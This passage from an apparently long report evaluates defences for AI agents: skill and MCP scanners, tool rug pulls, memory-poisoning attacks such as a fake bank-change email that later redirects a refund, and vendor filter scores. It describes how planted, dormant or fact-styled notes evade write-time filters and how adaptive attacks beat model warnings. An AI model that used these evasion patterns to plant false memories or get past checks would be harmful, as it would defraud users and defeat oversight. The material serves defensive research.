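| ClawHub's own rules | None | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | None | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
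| Cisco skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 11.9% | 16.6% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | None | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 scored best overall among the scanners that hubs use. It missed 4.9 percent of malicious skills and flagged 17.8 percent of harmless ones. A free alternative, skill-vetter, did better overall with the same model. It is a skill that tells a coding agent how to audit other skills.

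Changing the language model can affect the results as much as changing the product. SkillSpector missed far fewer attacks with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6, but flagged three times as many harmless skills. A vendor's score is therefore hard to use unless the vendor names the model used. More expensive scans weren't reliably better. At commercial prices, a scan with AI-Infra-Guard and GPT-5.4 cost about 55 cents per skill, while Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 cost 0.04 cents and caught more.

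The averages include some very poor results on skills that attackers had actually published. In one set of 95 such skills, AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6 percent with Qwen3.6 but only 9.5 percent with DeepSeek-V4, another open-weight model. Cisco's scanner caught over 90 percent of the same set with either model, but 38.9 percent with GPT-5.4.

Verdicts also changed between runs of the same scanner. The researchers scanned the dataset containing those 95 skills three times with Qwen3.6. SkillSpector gave inconsistent verdicts on 57.4 percent of the skills, AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3 percent and Cisco's scanner on 16.3 percent. The overall scores moved much less, because changes in one direction largely cancelled changes in the other, but that is little help to a company deciding about one skill. Before the marketplace adopts a refund skill from a public hub, it should scan the skill several times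 and have a person read it if the verdicts differ.

### Why scanners get skills wrong

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms by hand. Of these, 36 percent concerned access to passwords, keys, settings or other local data, which useful skills often need. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key, which is how the skill logs in. A genuine refund skill could set off the same alarm because it has to log in to the payment system.

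Another 19 percent of the findings concerned code that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled its input. In nearly all of these cases, either the input came from the user's own computer or the scanner had misread the code, for instance by treating a documentation example as code that runs.

Scanners that use only rules mostly missed attacks because they had no matching pattern or because the attack was written in ordinary English. Scanners with a language model more often found the attack but let it through. Depending on the scanner, between 64 and 90 percent of their misses happened because the scanner rated the finding too low or dismissed it on review.

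AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses. In 90 of them its reason was, roughly, that the skill's files contained no program to carry out the malicious instructions. skill-vetter made the same mistake 92 times. An agent carries out written instructions itself, so an attacker needs only the English text. The scanners' reasoning would be sensible for a text document that a person is going to read.

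Some of this is easy to fix. The researchers added two passages to skill-vetter's instructions, one telling it not to dismiss attacks for reasons like these and the other describing normal behaviour. They tested the new version on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills they hadn't used before. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9 and the number of missed attacks from 11 to 6. Most other combinations also improved, usually by less.

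### Scanners that rarely agree

Running several scanners and looking for agreement seems a natural way to deal with these errors. On the public hubs, though, scanners seldom agree.

Koc and colleagues published a dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills in June 2026. It records the results of three scanners: a set of pattern rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus programs. Koc works at the OpenClaw Foundation, whose project runs ClawHub, and several co-authors work at NVIDIA, so the team was partly studying its own products. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. In 81.9 percent of those cases only one did, and all three flagged just 468 skills.

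The 81.9 percent is mostly due to SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of all the skills, while each of the other scanners flagged fewer than 8 percent. SkillSpector accounted for 91 percent of the skills that only one scanner flagged. Scanners that flag such different numbers of skills can't agree very often. But even after allowing for chance, each pair agreed only slightly more than random flagging would produce.

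Koc and colleagues write that this "does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners themselves", because each one looks for a different danger. That is partly true. VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector warns about risky capabilities that a legitimate skill may also have. But some scanners could also be wrong, and the dataset can't show how often. Its final labels come from an automated reviewer, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the team hasn't yet released its human judgements.

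SkillSpector's detection rate varies widely with how skills are labelled and how the scanner is set up. It flagged only 14 of the 206 skills (6.8 percent) that ClawHub's automated reviewer labelled malicious. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it caught at least 52 percent of malicious skills, even without a language model. Koc and colleagues suggest that the evidence against the 206 often lay in bundled code or in a skill's origins, which SkillSpector doesn't fully examine in ClawHub's system. Some of the 206 were not attacks on the user. One openly helped agents get past websites' checks for bots, and ClawHub had banned it on policy grounds.

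Different scanners on another hub disagreed in much the same way. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, March 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the hub Skills.sh. Three were the hub's own, one was Cisco's, and the researchers built the fifth on GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills. Of these, 6,032 (72 percent) had a flag from only one scanner, and 33 had flags from all five.

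The researchers suspected that most of the flags were false, because the scanners had examined each skill without the project it belonged to. A command to delete a database, for example, is less alarming in a project for managing databases. For 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own had flagged, they had a language model compare the skill with the surrounding project on GitHub. Only 15 cases (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious.

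The context probably removed many false alarms, but 0.52 percent likely underestimates the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The language model read only a few hundred lines from each project, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can publish a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15 percent of the projects could still be malicious. The researchers also had to leave out ClawHub, the site of the ClawHavoc campaign, because its skills don't come with a GitHub project.

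### Recall of 95, 61 or 22 percent

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026) compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with experience in software security each read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They judged that 69 deserved human review. The table gives the results, weighted to represent the 276 skills the sample came from.

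| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner based on a language model | 61.06% | 18.72% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% |
| Pattern rules | 21.67% | 4.62% |

Recall of at most 61 percent is far below the 95 percent that Cisco's scanner reached in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Differences between the scanners are probably not the main reason for the gap.

Yang and colleagues asked whether a scanner catches malicious skills, while Xiong and Zhang asked whether a skill deserves a person's attention. Yang and colleagues sorted the skills they had collected from public hubs by intent and harm, and left out those that were risky but not malicious or whose purpose was unclear. Xiong and Zhang's question covers many of these doubtful cases. VirusTotal is unlikely to detect that a non-malicious skill handles customers' data carelessly, because it wasn't built to look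 for that.

The samples also differ. Researchers had constructed 643 of the 886 malicious skills in the larger study, and constructed attacks tend to resemble one another. When Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 on a collection they hadn't used before, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills (71 percent), compared with 7 percent in the main test. Xiong and Zhang could use only skills whose files had stayed the same since March, so their sample probably contains too many abandoned skills.

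The studies also differ in which verdicts they count as detections. Xiong and Zhang counted a "suspicious" verdict as a detection. Across the registry, the language-model scanner had labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, so counting only "malicious" verdicts would have reduced its recall to almost zero. Yang and colleagues counted only "malicious" verdicts from ClawHub's own rules, which helps explain why those rules caught just 7.4 percent in their test.

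A company that wants to block attacks automatically should consult Yang and colleagues' results, but malicious skills are rare enough that most alarms will be false. For a company that hopes to skip reading any skill with a clean scan, the relevant finding is Xiong and Zhang's estimate that 24 percent of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged still deserved review.

### When approval lapses

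A scan's result applies only to the version scanned. The operator of an MCP server can offer a harmless tool, wait until companies have approved it and then change its description or code. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that a registry assesses a tool's description and expected behaviour at submission, but malicious behaviour may appear only when an agent runs the tool.

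One defence is to pin the approved tools. The company stores a fingerprint of each tool's description, a short code calculated from the text, and compares it with the current description's fingerprint whenever the agent connects. If the two differ, the agent can't use the tool until someone approves it again. MCP-Scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs, offers pinning. Pinning works well for detecting changed descriptions but, like any check of the tool list alone, misses changes that affect only the server's code. If the server runs on another company's computers, the marketplace can't inspect that code.

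Skills can also change after approval. Skills.sh doesn't store the skills it lists but sends users to the author's project on GitHub, so they get whatever is there that day. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and one other hub whose listings pointed to seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this, and advised the hubs to distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

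The marketplace can protect itself more easily with a skill than with a remote server, because a skill is a folder. The marketplace can download the folder once, scan and read it, and have every assistant load that copy. It would need to scan each update before replacing the copy, and check that the agent doesn't fetch anything else from the internet when it follows the skill's instructions or runs its scripts.

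## Protecting what an agent remembers

An agent adds to its memory while working, sometimes from text that strangers wrote, so a company can't approve the memory once and then lock it, as it can with a skill.

### One note, from email to payment

In the memory version of the refund attack, a thief posing as the pottery firm emails the marketplace in March, saying only that the firm has changed banks and giving a false account number. That number then passes through four stages.

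1. Write: the refund assistant, or a separate program that reviews its conversations, saves the new account number for later.
2. Storage: the note sits among thousands of genuine ones. Someone may delete the email in the meantime, but the note stays.
3. Recall: in April an employee asks for another refund to the firm. The memory system picks out notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context.
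4. Action: the model calls the payment tool with the thief's account number.

The delay makes this attack hard to catch. A check on the April conversation finds an honest request from an employee and a note that the assistant wrote itself. The only suspicious text was the March email. If the filter missed it then, the attack won't be caught later unless something examines the note again when the assistant recalls it.

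Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of an attack with a longer delay. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant changes its memory, and from then on the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule.

An agent can also save a note without anyone telling it to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an agent comes to save one. The agent may do so because someone tells it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep whatever seems useful. It may also condense a long conversation to save space, or turn a finished job into a procedure for next time. Only the first way needs an explicit command, so a filter that looks for commands can miss the other three.

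The attacker also faces a difficulty, because a planted note must be stored, recalled and then followed. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages separately for notes meant to change an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory of Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.5 percent of attacks got their note stored. The system recalled 94 percent of the stored notes when a later task was related to them, and the agent followed 60 percent of those recalled. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 3 percent. Across the six models studied, the whole attack worked in 3 to 66 percent of related tasks and in at most 5 percent of unrelated ones.

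A company can place a control at each stage, though each leaves something open.

| Stage | Available controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Content filters, comparison with the user's request, rules on what to keep | Whether a plausible fact is true |
| Storage | Permissions, tamper detection, version history | Whether the note was already false when the agent saved it |
| Recall | A second screening, preference for trusted sources | Whether an untrusted source was right |
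| Action | Fixed rules on tool calls, human approval | Which note the wrong value came from |

### Copilot's checks on saving

Microsoft 365 Copilot focuses on protecting memory as it is saved. Microsoft says its classifiers inspect content for injected instructions and remove them before Copilot saves anything. A second check, Task Adherence, compares a planned tool call with what the user wanted. If an employee asked only for a summary of a supplier's email and Copilot tried to save a new bank account, that action wouldn't match the request.

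Microsoft says it designed Copilot to run this check on every "explicit" memory write, which presumably means whenever the model calls a memory tool. Microsoft doesn't say whether the check also covers what Copilot infers from a conversation and keeps on its own.

Copilot also records memory updates in the customer's audit log, where security staff can search for them under the field name MemoryUpdated. An investigator could see that a memory changed on the day the email arrived. Microsoft says it aims to trace the whole path from the source text to the memory to its influence on later work, but it describes only the update record as available to analysts today.

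One of Microsoft's five design principles is to check memories again at recall for relevance, age and tampering. Microsoft says the principles guide its investments, but it does not list a recall check among its current protections. It gives no detection rates for any of these controls.

### AgentCore's partitions

Amazon's AgentCore Memory concentrates on storage. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* explains how a company divides the memory into namespaces, separate areas for each user, session or team. When the agent makes a call, the system fills in the user's identity. AWS's permission system, which runs outside the model, then decides which namespaces the agent may read or write and refuses requests for any others.

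A note planted through one employee's assistant therefore can't reach another employee's assistant if the company keeps their memories separate. But the company may want its assistants to share supplier records. Every refund assistant needs to know how the pottery firm likes to be paid, so the marketplace would naturally put such notes in a shared namespace, which AWS accepts if the company has planned and authorised it. A false account number stored there would reach every assistant that uses the namespace.

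AgentCore marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so an investigator can recover earlier versions. Customers who also want to detect tampering can add a signature, which is a code calculated from the record and a secret key. The agent's program recalculates the code whenever it reads the record, and a mismatch means someone has changed the text.

AWS says this verification "catches poisoning attempts", but it catches only notes that someone altered after the agent saved them. If the assistant itself saved the thief's account number, the note has a valid signature and passes verification.

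According to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, AgentCore's built-in methods filter personal information out of long-term records by default, but customers must add their own protection against injected instructions. AWS recommends running its Bedrock filter before the agent stores an event and again before AgentCore condenses events into long-term memory. It also warns against checking only what users type, since text also comes from tools, other agents and the condensing step.

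AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* sorts customers into five maturity levels. Signature checks on every read and a single screening process for all routes into memory do not appear until level four, so a company that has just switched on AgentCore Memory has neither.

### Agent Memory Guard's snapshots

OWASP's Agent Memory Guard is a free program that developers place between an agent and its memory store to screen reads and writes. OWASP lists detectors for injected instructions, leaked secrets, unusual sizes, rapid changes and edits to protected fields. A policy file determines whether the guard allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each finding. For fields that should never change, such as a user's ID, the guard keeps a fingerprint of the content and raises an alarm if the content no longer matches it.

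If the marketplace kept suppliers' account numbers in a protected field, the guard would stop the assistant from changing them, however innocent the email sounded. The guard wouldn't protect an account number that the assistant wrote into an ordinary note.

The guard also takes snapshots, so an operator can return the memory to an earlier state. To remove a false note this way, the operator has to know when it arrived, and loses every genuine note the assistant has saved since.

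Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that in the project's own tests, the guard caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. Fifteen samples are too few to show a low false positive rate, because a guard that wrongly flagged 18 percent of harmless entries would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 15. The percentages suggest that 17 of the 40 attacks involved leaked secrets and oversized entries, not false or hostile notes. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the current detectors "a first layer" and says the project plans tests by attackers who know the rules.

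### Permission to store a false fact

Permissions and partitions control who can read or change a memory, but they don't check whether it is true. In the March attack, the employee's own assistant saves the note in the employee's own partition, which the permissions allow.

A content filter doesn't solve the problem either. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory product that his company makes. He used a standard set of questions whose answers are scattered through long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, he added three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in plain words. One, for example, gave the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. The 360 false entries made up 1.2 percent of the memory.

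Aegis screens every write to memory. Its filter looks for instructions, and in one test it caught 83 percent of indirect prompt injections, with false alarms on only 1.5 percent of harmless texts full of suspicious words. In a separate test, it refused none of the 360 false entries, which contained no instructions, and the agent's share of correct answers fell from 85 to 30 percent. That test gave the attacker the questions in advance. A real attacker would have to guess them, which isn't hard if the agent only handles refunds.

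Documents that imitate company policy are hard to detect for the same reason. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 such documents, and 65 got past AprielGuard, a classifier whose training included memory poisoning. AprielGuard had caught every example of two older attacks.

If a filter can't assess a fact, the memory system can at least take its source into account. Aegis does this at recall by including trust in the source in each note's total score. In the version Karunanidhi shipped, similarity to the question had a weight of 0.60 and trust in the source had 0.15. The user's own conversations had a trust value of 0.7, and outside sources had 0.

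- A genuine note gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points for its source.
- The false notes repeated the wording of the questions, so their similarity was 0.32 higher, which gained them 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192 points.

The false notes outscored the genuine ones, and accuracy was 32 percent, within chance variation of the 30 percent measured without the defense. Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. With these weights, a genuine note gained 0.245 points and a false one 0.144, and accuracy recovered to 47.5 percent.

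The stronger setting also blocks true information. In a further test without any attack, Karunanidhi labelled the notes that held the true answers as coming from outside. Accuracy dropped from 86 to 4 percent because none of those notes reached the model. With that setting, the refund assistant would ignore a supplier's genuine change of bank as well as a thief's fake one. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the recalled material may come from untrusted sources, so that some always gets through, but he hasn't built this.

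Any such scheme depends on the source label staying with the data. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, a research defence that labels data by how much the system should trust it. When an agent saved a document in one session and reopened it in the next, the label was lost in 101 of 110 cases. Their own version stored the label with the document and blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

For the refund, the rule allowing payment only to the account in the contract system is simpler, because it works no matter which note the assistant recalls.

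### Companies that ask to be remembered

The best field evidence concerns marketing departments trying to plant promotional text in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and, in a study published in February, reported 50 different attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

Most of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Users who clicked got a summary, but the request that opened in their assistant also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools whose makers advertised them as a way to get cited in AI answers.

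In the study, Microsoft counted attempts to poison assistants' memory, whether or not they worked, so Ahad and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as finding 31 companies "actively poisoning AI assistant memory". Microsoft says the effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in Copilot. It doesn't say how many links it reviewed, so nobody can work out how common the practice is.

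A check like Task Adherence may miss these links, because the request to remember the company arrives in the user's own message, so the memory write appears to match what the user asked for. Microsoft doesn't explain how its check treats them. It gives security teams searches for links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Those searches can show who received or clicked such a link, but the team then has to look in the assistant's memory to see whether it saved anything.

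### Research defences under test

Several groups have tested ways to keep false notes out of an agent's memory, nearly all of them research methods. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, a single note is harmful by itself. In the next, several notes each look plausible and mislead the agent only when it recalls them together. In the hardest, a note has no effect until a certain kind of task comes up.

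The table shows how often the planted memory changed the agent's answer in the way the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single harmful note | Several notes combined | Dormant note | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Sanitisation of memory entries | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| PromptGuard, a small injection classifier | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
| Consistency check on writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
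| Language model as judge on writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks at the write stage have a structural blind spot for the two harder kinds of attack. Their results support this for sanitisation, which removed about four-fifths of the successful attacks that used single notes but only about half of those that used dormant notes. The support is weaker for the language-model judge, which removed about three-quarters of both. Attacks with dormant notes also succeeded very often without the checks, which explains some of the successes that remained.

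With the combined defences, accuracy on ordinary work fell only slightly, from 94.4 to 93.8 percent. But about one attack in ten still succeeded, and the test cases were fixed in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the defences.

Defences did much worse against a different set of attacks. *MemForm* (2026) tested sanitisation from the same earlier paper that Gao and colleagues used, and found that it helped little. With a language-model judge, more than 60 percent of attempts still succeeded for three types of attack.

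Existing prompt injection filters miss many attacks. In June 2026, Dash and colleagues tested four of them on attacks against two open-source agents. The best was PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injected instructions. It caught 68 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. It caught 84 percent of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or patterns, but only 43 percent of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks reduced the share it caught to 62 percent. DataFilter, the Berkeley filter that edits text, caught 23 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 53 percent of harmless texts.

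The design of the agent mattered as much as the filter. Hermes, which saves notes freely and loads them at the start of every session, stored the planted note in 67 percent of cases. OpenClaw, which saves less and looks in its memory only when the model triggers a search, stored it in 34 percent. Stored notes influenced a later session 65 percent of the time on Hermes and 17 percent on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. *MemoryDojo* (2026) also found large differences between memory systems, but left testing defences to later work.

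### Checking twice

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studied a case very similar to the refund, in which an email falsely announces a colleague's new address. Five unprotected memory systems stored such notes about 98 percent of the time. PromptArmor caught 85 percent of the planted texts that gave orders, but 6 percent of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

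Their own defence, AM-Sentry, checks notes when the agent writes them and when it recalls them. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate note from 0 to 1 for usefulness (*u*), trust (*r*), type (*t*) and origin (*o*). Ordinary code keeps the note if 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* is above 0.4 and *t* × (1 − *o*) is below 0.6. The second formula is meant to catch risky notes from doubtful sources. But instructions get a type score of 1 and facts get 0, so the result for a fact is always 0, and bank account details from a doubtful source would be kept if they looked useful.

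At its strictest setting, AM-Sentry applies a better test and rejects a note if it finds that the note could change what the agent does, for example by redirecting messages. This setting let through about 15 percent of planted notes with three of the four models as judge, and 77 percent with the fourth, the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding the second check at recall lowered the final success rate to under 12 percent on the three better models and to 20 percent on Llama. The recall check helps most when the first check is weak. Torres and colleagues found only a small loss in ordinary performance, but they chose the weights by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

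*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences only in ordinary use, with no attacks. Two never reacted, and a third blocked 0.4 percent of conversation turns. The fourth, which checks memories at recall, withheld at least one memory from 15 percent of questions, and a review of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for only 2. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, perhaps because the other recalled memories were enough, but the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

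### Warnings in the model's instructions

A simpler defense is to tell the model not to save anything that an outside document asks it to save. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested several such warnings against both a fixed attack and an adaptive one. One was a simple instruction, another was a longer version that software had refined against attacks, and a third combined the simple instruction with markers around all outside text.

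The table gives the share of 500 documents that got a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs stored.

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Refined warning | Refined warning, adaptive attack | Simple warning and markers, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
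| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

(For DeepSeek under the adaptive attack on the refined warning, the paper's text gives 21.8 percent.)

The refined warning protected Claude and Gemini against the adaptive attack, mostly protected GPT-5.4, and did not protect Kimi, although it had looked effective on all six models against the fixed attack. Markers worked far better on Kimi and far worse on DeepSeek. A company can't assume that a warning that worked on one model will protect another.

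The program around the model also affects how often it stores false memories. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every one in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Each figure therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. All six models date from before the summer of 2026.

### No outside test of the three products

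There appears to be no independent test of the memory controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot, AgentCore or Agent Memory Guard. The laboratory results come from tests of research defences and general injection filters, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how often Copilot's classifiers would catch the March email.

The closest evidence comes from a small trial on live assistants. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks per assistant by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these aren't typical success rates. The results do show that products people were using were vulnerable, including Claude, whose model had resisted attacks better than the others in the laboratory.

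Aegis is also a released product tested by its maker, Karunanidhi. He found that its default setting had no effect, which is more believable than a good score would have been because he had every reason to want a good one.

### Finding the note afterwards

When a planted note does cause harm, investigators may blame the model instead of the agent's memory. Ahad and colleagues describe a company whose reports to its board keep including customer IDs, against its own rules. Staff retrain the model, but the problem returns because a false policy document is still in the agents' shared memory. When the researchers ran an existing tool for tracing the causes of agent failures on 64 cases where memory was at fault, it attributed all of them to the model.

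Investigators can also check a log of memory writes. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, records every write and the note it created, so investigators can trace a suspicious note to the call that planted it. The marketplace would also want to log which notes the assistant recalled before each payment. Without that second log, an investigator who starts from the April refund has no direct way to find the note from March.

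Investigators can then test a suspect note by removing it and running the job again. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, removing the planted notes corrected 89 to 96 percent of the corrupted answers. A more elaborate version of this test, built by Ahad and colleagues, identified the responsible entry in 87.5 percent of cases without flagging a harmless one.

Asking the assistant to forget the note isn't enough. *MemSecBench* (2026), which tests repair as well as attack, counts a repair only if a check of the stored memory confirms it, regardless of what the agent says it has deleted. The assistant may also have merged the thief's account number into a longer note that correctly describes how the pottery firm likes to be paid. *memorywire*'s recovery tool sets such mixed notes aside for a person to review, because deleting them would also delete the genuine part.

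## How vendors' scores and rankings are produced

Content filters have more published numbers than memory controls do. F5 advertises that its filter blocked 98.36 percent of attacks, and a Beijing company reports that its filter beats those of Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. Many analysts' rankings, "top 7" lists and buyer's guides contain no measurements. For any score or ranking, it helps to ask who paid for it, who chose the attacks, what counted as success and what the test left out.

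### F5's 98.36 percent

F5 commissioned SecureIQLab, a testing company in Texas, to attack AI Guardrails, the filter F5 acquired with CalypsoAI. F5 (2026) reports that the filter blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attack inputs in ten categories and let 323 through. F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test, so SecureIQLab presumably chose the attacks.

A commissioned test can be sound. This one was large enough that chance would shift the score by only about 0.2 points either way if the inputs were independent, but F5 doesn't say how many of them were variations on the same attack.

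The score came from a test that used only attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. F5 advertises the score without giving the filter's false positive rate. SecureIQLab's full report may include that rate, but F5 offers the report only to people who fill in a form.

F5 also doesn't describe an attacker who could study the filter's responses and try again. Other filters did so badly against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues that a high score against a fixed set would be weak evidence that F5's filter can stop a determined attacker.

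In this test, the filter succeeded if it blocked an input. F5 reports 98.68 percent for "excessive agency", a category about agents using tools they shouldn't, but it doesn't describe a working agent with a mailbox or a payment tool in the test. The filter seems to recognise text that pushes an agent to overstep, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions it would prevent.

F5's blog post gives a score of 99.33 percent for "prompt injection", but its main page about the test labels the result "direct prompt injection", in which the attacker types to the model. F5 advertises no separate score for indirect injections, such as the email in the refund example.

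F5 gives scores for six of the ten categories. Five are above the overall score, and the sixth, unsafe outputs, is 95.7 percent. If all ten categories were the same size, the other four would average about 97.9 percent. That average is not alarming, but a buyer may care most about one of those four categories.

### The same filter at 95 percent

SecureIQLab also tested AI Guardrails together with F5's web application firewall, which protects websites against more traditional attacks. F5 reported both tests in the same blog post.

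| | Filter alone | Filter with web firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 19,679, all attacks | About 2,000, attacks and harmless items |
| Prompt injection blocked | 99.33% | 95% |
| Overall score | 98.36% | 97.09% |
| Advertised false positive result | None | For the web firewall only |

The filter missed about one prompt injection in 150 in the first test and one in 20 in the second. An attacker making fifty independent attempts would have a 29 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter at the first rate and a 92 percent chance at the second.

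F5 doesn't say how many prompt injections the smaller test included, so chance may explain part of the difference. The two tests probably also used different attacks. Both results can be correct, because each measures the filter against one set of attacks, and a buyer has no obvious reason to prefer the higher one.

The second test was better designed in one respect, because SecureIQLab measured the web firewall without the filter and then with it, which shows what the filter added. The score against attacks on language models rose from 19 to 97 percent. The test also included harmless items, and F5 reports "93.4% false positive avoidance" for the web firewall, which presumably means it wrongly flagged 6.6 percent of them. F5 gives no such figure for the AI filter.

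F5 lists perfect scores for six of OWASP's ten categories of web attack and an average of 92.1 percent for all ten. If the categories count equally, the four whose scores F5 doesn't list averaged about 80 percent. The same calculation for attacks on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, gives about 77 percent for the three unlisted categories. These categories have little to do with AI agents, but readers can apply the calculation to any advertisement that gives an average and only the best results.

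### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Attacks can still succeed against a product with a perfect score. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which classifiers replace most requests for the user's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that users had been approving 93 percent of these requests and tended to stop paying attention.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode in 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models. In August 2026 a security researcher reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) that attacks on one of those models in auto mode succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time, on a small sample.

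The two results are consistent. The testers ran each scenario ten times, so the 720 attempts cover only 72 different situations. Even if those were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with about 4 percent of attacks working. Researchers and real attackers search for an attack that works rather than sampling at random. Keeping the scenarios from Anthropic was good practice, because a vendor can't tune its product to attacks it hasn't seen.

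### When the laboratory pays

Testing companies often earn money from the companies they test. SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* offers vendors custom tests under the heading "Elevate Your Brand". Vendors have little reason to advertise commissioned tests that went badly, so buyers mostly see the ones that went well. This selection is a likelier problem than the laboratory adjusting its results, which selling custom tests doesn't imply. Whether F5 could have kept a poor score private depends on its contract with SecureIQLab, which neither company appears to have published.

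SecureIQLab does publish unflattering results when it pays for a test itself. In one such comparison of 12 cloud firewalls, the best scored 62 points higher than the worst.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a planned comparison of AI security products. It lists 18 under consideration, including products from F5 and Lakera, as well as Prisma AIRS and Google's Model Armor. The plan has 24 attack scenarios and eight harmless ones that an overly strict filter might block, such as security training material that quotes an attack or a request to summarize a long contract. Each product starts with the settings its vendor recommends. Some attacks build up over several messages, and human testers look for ways around the filters as well as running scripts.

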